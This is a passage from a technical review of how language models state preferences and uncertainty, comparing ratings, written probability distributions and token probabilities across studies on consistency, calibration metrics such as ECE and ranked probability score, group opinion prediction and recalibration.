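Here $v$ is the most the user would pay, $p$ is the listed price, and $d(A,B)$ is the change in B's price that would make the two offers equally attractive. Suppose the model estimates that a user would pay up to $350 for a flight that costs $300, and up to $480 for one that costs $400. The first flight is a gain of $50 and the second a gain of $80, so the second could cost $30 more before the user stopped preferring it. If the model is asked for this price change directly and answers that the second flight would have to be $20 cheaper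 to match the first, the two methods recommend different flights.

A second test used only the direct comparisons. The answer for A against B should equal the answer for A against an intermediate offer plus the answer for that offer against B.

Ford and colleagues asked each of six models 300 questions, 15 times each, and compared the averages. In the table, a failure means that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two results excluded zero. A reversal means that the two methods clearly favoured opposite offers.

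| Model | Failures, intermediate offer (of 96) | Reversals | Failures, most the user would pay (of 48) | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66 | 4 | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51 | 1 | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 0 | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38 | 0 | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 2 | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6 | 0 | 20 | 1 |

About 5% of the comparisons would fail by chance, or roughly five of the 96 and two of the 48. Most models failed far more often, especially when the test combined the two types of question. Reversals were much rarer, so most inconsistencies wouldn't have changed which of the two offers an assistant recommended.

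The failure counts alone are a poor way to rank the models. Qwen has the fewest failures. But when Ford and colleagues fitted one set of item values to all of a model's answers, Qwen's answers about hotels were off by an average of 45% of the price, the largest error of any model. Its answers probably varied so much between calls that the tests couldn't distinguish inconsistency from noise. For flights and apartments, the errors were between 1.6% and 6.1% for all six models.

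Breaking a comparison into smaller steps made the models' answers less consistent. On four test paths, each of which changed only flight time or apartment size, GPT-5.5's total differed from its direct answer by 6% of the price with two steps and by 12% with sixteen. For GPT-OSS 120B, the gap grew from 8% to 36%. The errors may accumulate because the models round each small difference to a convenient number of dollars, but the study didn't test this.

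Ford and colleagues used one fixed wording for each type of question, so their results don't show how much paraphrasing matters. People also give inconsistent answers about what they would pay, but the study collected no human answers, so it doesn't show whether the models are less consistent than the people they stand in for.

Words such as "likely" are a compromise between a rating and a percentage. *IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had models judge yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Each case combined favourable and unfavourable factors. If the labels reflect an underlying probability, a stronger case should never get a lower label than a weaker one. This held in 87.6% of 7,680 pairs of cases.

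They think models are more consistent with such labels than with exact numbers, because people write "likely" far more often than precise probabilities. They may be right, but a coarse scale also hides small reversals. If a model gives 74% and 71% for two cases that should be ranked the other way round, it may still label both "likely".

### Switching formats

Testing whether a rating agrees with a distribution requires a rule for which rating the distribution implies. If the probabilities of ratings 1 to 5 are 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10%, the most likely rating is 1, the median is 2 and the mean is 2.25. A written rating of either 1 or 2 could count as agreement, so it makes sense to choose the rule before looking at the answers.

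In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Sun and Zhang compared three ways of obtaining probabilities in a study of diaper purchases. GPT-4o played a shopper who could buy Pampers, Huggies or neither. It made 1,000 choices at each of 16 Pampers prices, from 25 to 40 cents per diaper, while Huggies always cost 30 cents. Because GPT-4o was simulating a shopper, its answers don't represent a belief about a particular user.

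The first two methods were to count the choices and to read the token probabilities at the point where the model named a brand. Sun and Zhang prove that these agree at temperature 1 not only for bare one-token answers but also when the model's phrasing varies, as long as one averages the token probabilities over many answers. The token probabilities vary less from one answer to the next:

$$\mathrm{Var}(c)=\mathrm{Var}(b)+\mathbb{E}[b(1-b)]$$

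Here $b$ is the probability of Pampers just before the model names a brand, and $c$ is 1 if it names Pampers and 0 otherwise. The last term is the extra variation from drawing one brand at random. If $b$ were 0.7 in every answer, the token probabilities wouldn't vary, but the choices would still have a variance of 0.21. In the experiment, the average variance was 0.0046 for the token probabilities and 0.1109 for the choices, so counting choices takes about 24 times as many answers to reach the same precision.

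For the third method, Sun and Zhang asked the model to write the probability that it would choose each option. Its actual choices depended strongly on the price. It almost always chose Pampers when they were cheaper than Huggies, and about half the time at 34 cents. The probability it wrote for Pampers, however, stayed between 42% and 49% over the whole price range.

The written numbers clearly fail to predict what this model does when asked to choose. They also look wrong because demand should fall when a product's price rises from 25 to 40 cents. But the choices aren't necessarily a better picture of real shoppers, some of whom would presumably stay with Huggies even if Pampers were a few cents cheaper. Sun and Zhang didn't compare either set of answers with human purchases. The choices also depended on the answer format, with the model switching more sharply from one brand to the other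 when it had to reply with a single word.

As in the airport study, requests for a choice and for probabilities can have different correct answers, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove an error. But this difference doesn't justify a written probability that barely changes when the price changes a lot.

In a study published in October 2026, Jhang compared two formats for asking models for a probability and examined how the models revised it after learning something new. The models first estimated how likely a statement about a scene was, then estimated it again in a separate call, with an added sentence that made the statement more or less likely. In one format they wrote a single percentage. In the other they wrote five possible percentages with a weight for each, and Jhang took the weighted average. The five percentages are alternative estimates for one statement, unlike the five shares of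 a distribution over ratings.

| Model | Extreme answers, one percentage | Extreme answers, five estimates | Average movement, one percentage | Average movement, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 30% | 4% | 18.6 points | 10.7 points |
| OLMo 2 7B | 42% | 5% | 20.0 points | 6.3 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25% | 14% | 25.3 points | 22.8 points |

Extreme answers (at most 5% or at least 95%) became rarer in all 15 set-ups. The movement, meaning the average change in the expected direction, usually shrank too, though by very different amounts, and for Claude Sonnet 5.5 there was no clear change.

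Averaging explains part of this, because the average of five scattered estimates is rarely close to 0 or 100%. When Jhang used only the estimate with the highest weight, Qwen's loss of movement fell from 7.9 to 4.6 points. OLMo's loss stayed about the same, so its individual estimates must also have responded less to the new sentence.

The five-estimate format also revealed changes that a single percentage had hidden. When asked for one percentage, Qwen gave the same number before and after 23% of the sentences that should have raised it, compared with 5% when asked for five estimates. But the share of these sentences that moved its answer in the wrong direction rose from 14% to 34%. The single percentage looked steadier partly because it often didn't move, much as a rating can stay at 1 while the probabilities behind it change.

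The scenes come from a dataset that records only whether each sentence should raise or lower the probability. A move in the wrong direction is therefore an error, but the data don't show whether a move of 19 points is too large or one of 11 points too small. The smaller movement could reflect sensible caution or a failure to use the evidence.

Settling such a disagreement requires information from outside the model. Qiu and colleagues could tell which of Gemma's two formats was more accurate because they knew what each simulated user wanted. For a real user, the equivalent would be their own answer to the rating question or the flights they later book.

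## Calibration against one user and against a group

Once we know what some users really prefer, we can check a model's probabilities against the truth. A forecast for the price question consists of five probabilities, $p_1$ to $p_5$. Under the strictest definition of calibration, all five have to be right together:

$$P(Y=k\mid p_1,\dots,p_5)=p_k\quad\text{for every }k$$

If a model is calibrated, then among all users for whom it gives ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of 70, 10, 15, 5 and 0%, 70% should have a true rating of 1, 10% a true rating of 2, and so on. This is hard to test because a model rarely gives many users the same five numbers. A looser condition that suits an ordered scale uses running totals. When the model gives 80% to "2 or lower", the true rating should be 2 or lower in 80% of cases. Most studies test an even looser condition, which uses only the most likely rating and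 its probability.

### Error measures for an ordered scale

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how badly a model fails that loosest condition. It sorts $n$ forecasts into $M$ bins by the probability of the most likely point and compares each bin's average probability with how often that point was right:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

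A bare rating counts as a 100% forecast, so its ECE is its error rate. For a written distribution, ECE uses only the probability of the most likely rating and ignores the other four. If a model gives 70% to a rating of 1 and 30% to a rating of 2, its ECE can be zero even if every user who didn't choose 1 chose 5.

Three other measures score each forecast separately, using the probability of every point or of the true one:

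$$\mathrm{Brier}=\sum_{k=1}^{5}(p_k-o_k)^2\qquad \mathrm{Log\ loss}=-\ln p_y\qquad \mathrm{RPS}=\sum_{k=1}^{4}(F_k-O_k)^2$$

Here $y$ is the true rating, and $o_k$ is 1 if $k = y$ and 0 otherwise. $F_k$ is the probability that the rating is $k$ or lower, and $O_k$ is 1 if the true rating is $k$ or lower and 0 otherwise. RPS is the ranked probability score, which meteorologists developed for ordered categories such as light, moderate and heavy rain. Lower values are better for all three scores.

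Suppose the user's true rating is 1.

| Forecast | Brier score | Log loss | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 50% on 1, 50% on 2 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| B: 50% on 1, 50% on 5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| A bare rating of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare rating of 2 | 2 | infinite | 1 |
| A bare rating of 5 | 2 | infinite | 4 |

Suppose a user's true rating is 1, forecast A puts 50% on 1 and 50% on 2, and forecast B puts 50% on 1 and 50% on 5. The Brier score and log loss rate A and B equally, even though 5 is the opposite of what the user wants. The ranked probability score rates B worse because it uses running totals, and B's total stays at 50% until 5, while A's reaches 100% at 2. For a bare rating, the ranked probability score is the number of steps by which the rating is off, which makes it the most convenient measure for comparing the two formats. Log loss is useless for bare ratings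 because one wrong answer makes the average infinite.

All three scores are "proper", meaning that stating the true probabilities gives the best expected score. If the forecast of 70, 10, 15, 5 and 0% is right, its expected ranked probability score is 0.42, compared with 0.55 for a bare rating of 1 (lower is better). But if 90% of such users are really a 1 and the rest are a 2, the distribution scores 0.17 and the bare rating only 0.10. A written distribution therefore beats a rating only if its percentages are reasonably close to the truth.

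### One user's preference and a group's spread

Each user in the flight experiment has one true rating for price. If the model gives a 70% probability to a rating of 1 and the user's true rating is 3, the 70% may still have been reasonable. Calibration can be measured only across many users. More choices by the same user don't help, because they all reflect the same fixed preference.

If 50% of a survey group's members are at 1 on the scale, 20% at 2, 15% at 3, 10% at 4 and 5% at 5, the right answer to a question about the group is that whole distribution rather than a single rating. One group is enough to check a forecast, because the survey gives all five percentages.

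A model's forecasts can match a group exactly on average without showing how its members differ. The table shows three invented models that each write a forecast for every member of this group, and each model's forecasts average to the group's true shares.

| Forecast for each member | Average ranked probability score |
|---|---|
| 100% on the member's true rating | 0 |
| 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5% for everyone | 0.635 |
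| 100% on a rating, with the ratings shuffled at random among members | 1.27 |

All three models do perfectly when tested against the group's shares. But an assistant that used the shuffled forecasts would treat many bargain hunters as people who like expensive flights. In this group, writing the same shares for everyone scores 0.635, so a model has to score lower than that to show that it has learned something about individuals.

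If a model's forecasts are calibrated for the members of a group, their average must match the share of the group that chose each answer. The reverse isn't true. But most group studies ask the model one question about the whole group instead of collecting a forecast for each member, so a poor result in these studies doesn't rule out good forecasts for individuals.

In the purchase-intent surveys, leaving out personal details made Gemini's answers match the overall distribution better but rank the products much worse.

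### Predicting how a group divides

Most research comparing written distributions with other formats tests predictions about groups. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) asked five models how groups such as Democrats, women or people from a certain country would answer multiple-choice questions. It used 100 questions from American opinion surveys, 100 from international ones, and a new survey in which 346 people rated from 1 to 4 how likely they were to read certain books.

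The models wrote each distribution as percentages and, separately, as a sequence of 30 answers, as if 30 members of the group had replied in turn. For three of the models, the experimenters also read the token probabilities of the answer options. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real distribution, multiplied by 100, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Model | Written distribution | 30 written answers | Token readout |
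|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 22.6 | 32.5 | – |
| GPT-4 | 22.9 | 27.8 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24.4 | 32.8 | 49.5 |
| Claude Haiku | 25.4 | 30.9 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29.1 | 31.8 | 45.5 |

The token readouts did worse than giving every option the same probability, which would have scored 36.3. They put nearly all their probability on one or two options. The 30 written answers are at a disadvantage because even 30 random draws from the true distribution would be off by 11.5 on average.

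A single answer describes a divided group poorly. As another baseline, a forecaster that always put 100% on the group's most common answer would have scored 71.2.

Meister and colleagues ran a simpler test that required no knowledge of people. They told the models how likely a biased coin was to land heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated odds, whereas written percentages and sequences of 30 flips came much closer. Since the prompt stated the odds, missing knowledge can't explain the error in the token probabilities.

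The book survey is the closest of the three to user preferences, but prompting was less effective there at moving the models' answers towards those of a particular group. When the prompt only named the group, the models greatly overestimated Democrats' interest in books. On average, they assigned 13% to "very unlikely to read" and 25% to "very likely", while the real figures were 33% and 12%. Including five examples of the group's real answers to similar questions reduced the error considerably.

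People also estimated how groups would answer the American and book surveys. Their average distance was 25.0, compared with 20.4 for GPT-4's written distributions. Meister and colleagues don't find GPT-4's smaller distance very encouraging, because people are known to misjudge the opinions of their political opponents.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 45 models and 20 datasets, including moral dilemmas, personality tests and economic choices. It scores a perfect match as 100 and a forecast no better than giving every answer equal probability as 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

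In a side test of four families of open models, written distributions beat token readout for every post-trained model, and many of the token readouts scored far below zero. Token readout worked reasonably well for base models, which have had no post-training. This suggests that post-training causes much of the error in token probabilities, at least when they are used to describe how people differ.

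Post-training had mixed effects overall. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions and sorted the questions by how much people disagreed, measured as entropy divided by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1. Where people agreed, post-training improved the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and above about 0.8 the post-trained models did worse than the base models. (The invented group described earlier has an entropy of 0.83.) The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the base models' scores come from token readout and the post-trained models' scores come from written distributions.

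Post-trained models won't necessarily do well on individual users just because a user with one true rating has an entropy of zero. A question on which nearly everyone agrees is easy because the answer is common knowledge. A particular user's view of flight prices isn't common knowledge, and a confident prediction doesn't help if the model puts 95% on the wrong point.

The difference in targets may still help explain why Gemma's token readout did better than its written percentages in the flight experiment, while the group studies found the opposite. Concentrating the probability on one point is always wrong for a divided group, but for a single user it is wrong only if the model picks the wrong point.

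Models also did worse when the group became more specific. The five best models scored between 1.3 and 4.6 points lower when predicting for a named subgroup than for the whole population. The drop averaged 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they were and only 1.2 for groups defined by gender. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which subgroups differed a lot, so these drops are probably larger than usual. An individual user is more specific than any of these groups, although an assistant can see the user's past choices, which these models could not.

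Neither study's score accounts for the order of the options. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) used the Wasserstein distance, which does. For a scale with evenly spaced points, it adds up the absolute differences between the running totals, whereas the ranked probability score adds up their squares. They divided the distance by its maximum and subtracted the result from 1, so a perfect match scores 1.

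They compared written distributions with answers to 144 questions from the World Values Survey in 66 countries. GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.862, but the measure is lenient. For the invented group above, giving each point 20% would score 0.75.

The main test also didn't tell the models which country to describe, so it measured whose opinions their default answers resembled. When the prompt named China, GPT-5's score for that country rose from 0.835 to 0.895. A model asked about a user can likewise answer inaccurately if it relies on its default picture of a traveller.

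### Choices, confidence and percentages for lotteries

In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, Marantz and Plonsky (2025) compared three ways for a language model to answer in a task that looks more like predicting a person's choice. People chose between two lotteries described only in words, for example as consistent but without any surprisingly high rewards. The model played the role of participants in the same 1,000 tasks. It either chose a lottery, chose one and gave its confidence from 0 to 100, or stated a preference from 0% (completely prefers B) to 100% (completely prefers A).

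The experimenters averaged the answers for each task. They fit a regression on 900 tasks to convert these averages into predictions, then tested it on the remaining 100.

| Answer format | Best mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Choice only | 0.0172 | 13 points |
| Choice with confidence | 0.0233 | 15 points |
| Percentage | 0.0283 | 17 points |

The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, in percentage points. Written percentages had the largest typical error, and the formats ranked in the same order in cross-validation on the 900 training tasks. Each format had its own regression, so a consistent tendency to answer too high or too low didn't add to its error. The percentages must have carried less information about which lotteries people would choose.

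The wording may be part of the reason. The percentage describes how strongly the model's character prefers A, but the target was the share of people who chose A. If everyone slightly prefers A, the correct strength might be 55% while the correct share is 100%. Counting simulated choices avoids this problem.

Although the prompts addressed the model as an individual, the results are evidence about a group. Each target was the share of about 31 people who chose A, and the study included no predictions of which people would choose it. With so few people, the shares are noisy, and this noise alone can raise the mean squared error by as much as 0.008.

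### Predicting a single right answer

Exam questions are more like a user's preference in one respect, because each has a single right answer. In *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) tested whether models judge their answers better when they have to give a probability to every possible answer than when they give one answer and their confidence in it, which is the usual method. The models reasoned in writing first in both cases.

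The results for GPT-4.1 on three sets of multiple-choice questions show where this helped. The Brier score here is a simpler version that uses only the probability of the chosen answer.

| Questions | Right answers | ECE, one confidence | ECE, distribution | Brier, one confidence | Brier, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 94% | 0.053 | 0.073 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 80–81% | 0.172 | 0.045 | 0.172 | 0.124 |
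| MedXpertQA (harder medicine) | 40–42% | 0.564 | 0.290 | 0.559 | 0.309 |

On the hardest set, the model's single confidence figures were off by 56 percentage points on average. Asking for a distribution halved the error, but it was still very large. On the easiest set, asking for a distribution made calibration slightly worse, and for DeepSeek-V3 the ECE rose from 0.029 to 0.096. When a model is right 94% of the time, other answers should get little probability, so asking for a full distribution may make it underconfident.

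The method did clearly worse on olympiad mathematics. When it wrote a distribution, Qwen3 4B's accuracy fell from 73% to 67%, and its ECE rose from 0.239 to 0.305. Wang and colleagues explain that a mathematical derivation usually leads to one result, so the model has no natural list of alternatives to compare. Training the model with a reward for both correct answers and accurate confidence removed most of this disadvantage.

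The price question lists five possible answers, all of them plausible for a user with only one or two recorded choices. It then resembles the hard multiple-choice questions, where distributions helped most. After forty consistent choices, it may resemble the easy ones, and a distribution could understate what the model has learned. This is only an analogy, because the model has to infer a user's preference from the conversation, whereas it answers exam questions from general knowledge. The study also scored only the chosen answer's probability, so it doesn't show whether the model divided the remaining probability correctly among the other answers.

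### When the measurement decides the winner

These studies disagree about whether written numbers or token probabilities are better, perhaps partly because researchers measure them differently. Kim and Kang read the token probability of the same answer after different prompts. They also compared it with the model's written confidence in 20 combinations of model and question set.

The evaluation included both ECE and AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence is assigned at random and 1 if every right answer gets a higher confidence than every wrong one.

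| Confidence measure | Average ECE (lower is better) | Average AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Written confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

After the bare question, the token probabilities were better calibrated than the written figures but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. After the original prompt, which asked for an answer and a confidence figure, the token probabilities were better on both measures.

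The two average ECEs for token probabilities are almost the same, but ECE changed a lot within each combination. The original prompt raised the average token probability from 0.15 to 0.73, which is closer to the accuracy of a model that is right 70% of the time but further from that of a model that is right 30% of the time. In 8 of the 20 combinations, changing the prompt changed which kind of confidence had the lower ECE, by a margin too large to attribute to chance. It also changed which kind had the higher AUROC in 8 combinations.

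Most of this effect came from the instructions in the prompt. Telling the model to reply with only a short guess changed the results much more than moving the word "Answer:" did.

The effect was smaller when the models chose a letter from a list of options, which is closer to choosing a digit from 1 to 5. In that format, changing the prompt never changed which measure had the better AUROC. Calibration still depended heavily on the prompt for one model, Qwen3.5 9B, but much less for the other four. For a rating question, the prompt therefore seems less likely to change which users the model is more certain about, but it can still change how certain the model appears. A claim that one format is better calibrated needs to include the prompt and the error measure.

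### Recalibrating with known choices

If a model is consistently too certain or too cautious, we can correct its numbers without changing the model. For a token readout, the simplest way is to choose a new softmax temperature afterwards. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. In the study by Meister and colleagues, this reduced GPT-4's distance from the true group distributions from 55.0 to 27.3, slightly better than the 27.8 for its 30 written answers. It reduced GPT-3.5's distance from 45.5 to 29.6, but Llama 3's only from 49.5 to 46.9, so Llama's probabilities must have had errors that flattening can't correct.

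In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) used a more flexible correction. They fitted a regression that predicts the true share of people who gave an answer from the probability a model assigned to it. They then applied the regression to new questions and rescaled the results to sum to 100%. The data came from three large surveys, and they used Liu and colleagues' score, multiplied by 100.

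Before the correction, the five main models averaged 80.1 with written distributions and 64.0 with five repeated answers. Afterwards they averaged 85.1 and 84.6, so the advantage of written distributions had almost disappeared. In a smaller test with four Llama models, corrected token readouts were the best method in 10 of 24 settings.

Some of this improvement may come from making every forecast flatter. On one of the surveys, nine of the 15 combinations of model and method had the same score, 80.3. If a model's probabilities have no predictive value, the regression predicts the same value for every answer, which becomes a uniform distribution after rescaling. This could explain the identical scores. The correction also tended to raise scores for groups the models had described badly and lower them for groups they had described well. For Central Africa, the average score for written distributions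 rose from 69.7 to 81.1, while for Northern Europe it fell from 86.2 to 84.1.

A flatter forecast can work better for a group but be less useful to an assistant, which needs to know how users differ. A corrected model is therefore worth comparing with the baseline from the invented group, a forecast that gives everyone the same shares.

To recalibrate for individual users, one needs some users whose true ratings are known, for instance because they answered the price question themselves. The procedure depends on the format:

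- For a token readout, try several temperatures and keep the one with the lowest average log loss or ranked probability score.
- For a written distribution, replace each 0 with a small number such as 1, raise every percentage to the power $1/T$ and rescale. With $T=2$, the answer 70, 10, 15, 5 and 0 becomes about 45, 17, 21, 12 and 5%. The best $T$ is again the one with the lowest score.
- For a bare rating, count the true ratings of all users to whom the model gave the same digit. If it rated 40 users as a 1 and their true ratings were 1 for 20 of them, 2 for 10, 3 for 6, 4 for 3 and 5 for one, then a 1 means 50, 25, 15, 7.5 and 2.5%.

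The count turns a bare rating into a distribution, but every user with that rating gets the same one. The other two corrections keep differences between those users, such as when the model gives one 90% and another 50%.

Often only the users' choices are known. In that case, one can test the forecasts on flights that the model hasn't yet seen the user choose. If $q_T(\theta)$ is the probability of a set of preferences $\theta$ after correction with temperature $T$, the probability that the user chooses flight $o$ is

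$$P_T(o)=\sum_\theta P(o\mid\theta)\,q_T(\theta)$$

The best $T$ is the one that gives the highest probability to the flights users chose. $P(o\mid\theta)$ should give some probability to choices that don't fit a user's preferences, such as 10% to each of the two flights the user should like less. Qiu and colleagues' participants often made such choices. Without this allowance, the fit would count their inconsistency as uncertainty about their preferences and flatten the distributions too much.

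The number of users matters more than the number of choices. Kambhatla and colleagues often needed only one to ten examples, but each was the full distribution of a surveyed group's answers, whereas one user supplies a single true rating. The estimate of a true 70% share has a standard error of about 10 percentage points with 20 users and nearly 5 with 100. This much data may be enough to fit one temperature, but not a separate correction at every point of the scale. The final test should also use different users from those used to find the correction.

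A correction that works in one setting may fail in another. Pham, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models under Domain Shift*, report that predictions of how a population will answer get worse when the culture or subject changes. They trained models to use a country's answers to related survey questions before writing a distribution, which reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the true answers by up to 44% on average compared with strong alternatives. An assistant's predictions could also get worse when it moves from flights to hotels, or from users with one recorded choice to users with forty.

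Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted to token probabilities after one prompt didn't work for another, even though the models, questions and answers were the same. Anyone who rewrites the rating question therefore has to fit the correction again.

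## Whether the written numbers reflect uncertainty inside the model

A model may have learned its written numbers from its training text, so good calibration doesn't show that they reflect uncertainty inside the model. "Inside" can also mean several things.

### Four meanings of internal uncertainty

Suppose a model writes 70% next to "strongly prefers a cheaper flight". One could compare this number with any of the following.

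| Meaning | How to measure it | What would match the 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | Token readout after the rating question | The digit "1" has a probability of 70% |
| Spread of sampled answers | Ask for the rating many times | About 70 of 100 answers are 1 |
| Information in the activations | Read the activations with a probe, or change them | A probe finds a value near 70%, and changing the activations changes the written number |
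| Behaviour | Compare the number with the model's decisions | The model recommends flights as an assistant with a 70% belief would |

The first two can differ if the model reasons in writing before it answers. The behavioural test checks only whether the 70% accounts for what the model does, without looking inside the model.

### Why token probabilities aren't automatically beliefs

In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) argue that researchers who treat token probabilities as beliefs mix up two tasks. One is estimating a distribution, such as how often each word follows a given text. The other is giving the best single response. The two tasks call for different probabilities even when the evidence is the same.

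Pretraining is the first kind of task. Let $f_k$ be the share of similar texts that continue with digit $k$, and $\pi_k$ the probability the model gives to that digit. Post-training often includes the second kind, in which a response earns a reward. If the right digit earns one point and any other digit earns nothing, and $q_k$ is the chance that $k$ is right, the two goals are

$$\text{minimise } -\sum_k f_k\ln \pi_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{maximise } \sum_k q_k\,\pi_k$$

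The first sum is smallest when $\pi_k=f_k$, so pretraining rewards a model for matching the spread in the text. The second is largest when all the probability is on the digit with the highest $q_k$. Suppose the evidence about a user gives ratings of 1 to 5 probabilities of 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10%. A model that samples its answers from these probabilities is right 26.5% of the time, while one that always answers 1 is right 40% of the time. The reward therefore favours putting a token probability of 100% on 1, even though that rating has a 60% chance of being wrong. If the reward depended on how close the answer was, the best policy would be to always answer 2, the median.

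Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier probabilities $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best probabilities are then

$$\pi_k\propto \pi_{\text{ref},k}\;e^{q_k/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the five digits start out equal and $\beta$ is 0.05, the 40% chance becomes a token probability of 94%. For a user with chances of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10%, the top digit gets 64%. So in this simplified case, the token probabilities are far too high, but they are still higher for the user with the clearer evidence. They carry information about uncertainty without being equal to it. This would fit the flight experiment, in which Gemma's token readout led to better flights than its written percentages.

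Real post-training covers many tasks and probably few questions about flight prices, but the concentration of probability it causes is well documented. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) reports that models trained on human feedback gave their most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9 when they continued their own text. On text written by people, they were slightly less certain than models without this training. A rating that follows the model's own written reasoning continues its own text, so the first result applies.

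Using a base model doesn't solve the problem, because its probabilities describe what people write. Wagner and Abend cite a study in which language models tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Similarly, travellers who don't care about fares may rarely write about them. A base model can also concentrate its probability on one answer, because a text that asks for a prediction usually continues with somebody's best guess rather than a random draw.

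The position paper recommends having the model write out the probabilities. Its argument shows that a written distribution is a suitable way to express uncertainty, but not that the numbers a model writes are reliable.

### The case for reading the tokens

The best-known argument for using token probabilities comes from linguistics. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of testing what a model has learned about English. One is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to "are" and "is" after the words "The keys to the cabinet". The other is to show the model the same words and ask which word is most likely to come next. If the model could report its own predictions perfectly, both methods would give the same result.

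Hu and Levy ran four experiments on six models. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose between a plausible and an implausible ending ("The archer released the arrow" or "the interview"), judge a sentence on its own, and pick the more grammatical of two sentences. Measuring the model's probabilities directly was nearly always at least as accurate as asking the model. The two methods agreed less the more the question differed from predicting the next word.

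They conclude that a wrong answer to a question about language doesn't prove that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. They compare this to the distinction linguists draw between competence (what a speaker knows) and performance (what the speaker does on a given occasion). The models they tested were small or are now old, and none were chat models.

The result supports token readout on the price question less strongly than it may seem. Hu and Levy's first experiment was meant to measure the probability of the next word, so reading that probability directly was very unlikely to give a wrong answer. After a rating question, the probability of "1" measures how likely the model is to write "1", and it is uncertain whether that reflects the user's taste.

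Hu and Levy also read token probabilities when they asked the model questions. For example, they asked whether a sentence was good English and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Reading token probabilities after a rating question is the same procedure, so in their terms it counts as prompting. It would be closer to their direct method to compare the probabilities the model assigns to each flight as the user's next choice, without asking about preferences.

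### When the true probabilities are known

Coin flips and die rolls have known probabilities, so a model's token probabilities can be checked against them. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat on ten requests, such as flipping a coin, rolling a die or picking a card, with instructions to reply only with the result. It sampled five answers per prompt and recorded the token probabilities. A second version of each prompt specified a fair coin or a uniformly random pick.

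| Task | True probability | GPT-4.1, plain / specified | DeepSeek-Chat, plain / specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 1.0 / 0.999 | 1.0 / 0.998 |
| Die roll | 0.167 | 0.96 / 0.924 | 0.3 / 0.593 |
| Playing card | 0.019 | 0.4 / 0.13 | 0.6 / 0.994 |

The figures are the average probabilities of the answers the models gave. Both models always answered "heads" for the coin and "4" for the die. Specifying a fair die or a random card moved GPT-4.1's probabilities somewhat closer to the true ones but moved DeepSeek's further away.

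In follow-up conversations, both models gave the correct odds in words. The model that puts 0.999 on "heads" can explain that a fair coin lands heads half the time, so its token probability isn't its best estimate of the odds. Meister and colleagues' test with biased coins, described earlier, supports this conclusion.

However, these tasks favour written numbers because a model can repeat the odds of a coin flip from textbooks without any access to its own uncertainty. No textbook gives the probability that a particular user wants a cheap flight after turning down a $370 one.

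### Can models describe their own samples?

*SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can write a summary of the answers it would give if asked the same question many times. The questions were open and factual, and a good summary might be "probably Paris, but possibly Marseille".

To score a summary, the method samples 50 answers to the question at temperature 1, then takes one more answer and hides one of its words. A second model guesses the hidden word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers. If the summary contains the same information as the answers, the model should give each possible word the same probability both times. The score is the average Wasserstein distance between the two probability distributions, and lower is better.

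The table shows the scores of four models, multiplied by 1,000. The first column is a baseline in which the model gives only its most likely answer. For the last column, the experimenters put 20 of the model's own sampled answers in the prompt, and the model summarises them.

| Model | Most likely answer only | Summary | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
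| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |

Without the samples in the prompt, the larger models' summaries were no better than a single answer and often worse. Four reasoning models had the same difficulty. Training a Qwen model on 10,000 good summaries improved its score only on the training questions. When the prompt included the samples, the summaries were about as good as the ones that people wrote from the same kind of material.

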